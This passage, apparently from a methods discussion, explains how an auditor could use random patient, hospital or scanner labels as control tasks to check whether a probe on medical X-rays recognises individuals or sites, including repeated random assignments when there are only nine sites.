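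In medical images, patients could take the place of words. The auditor would give each patient a random label, train the probe on some of that patient's X-rays and test it on the others. A high score would mean that the probe can recognise individuals. The objection about "love" has less force for a cue such as sex, which normally stays the same across a patient's images, than for a drain, which may be present in only some of them. If the real probe is tested only on new patients, recognising individuals can't improve its score, but recognising the hospital still can. The auditor can test for this by assigning the random labels to hospitals or scanners instead. With only nine sites, as in the Parkinson's study, the result would depend heavily on which sites shared a label, so the auditor would need to repeat the test with many random assignments.
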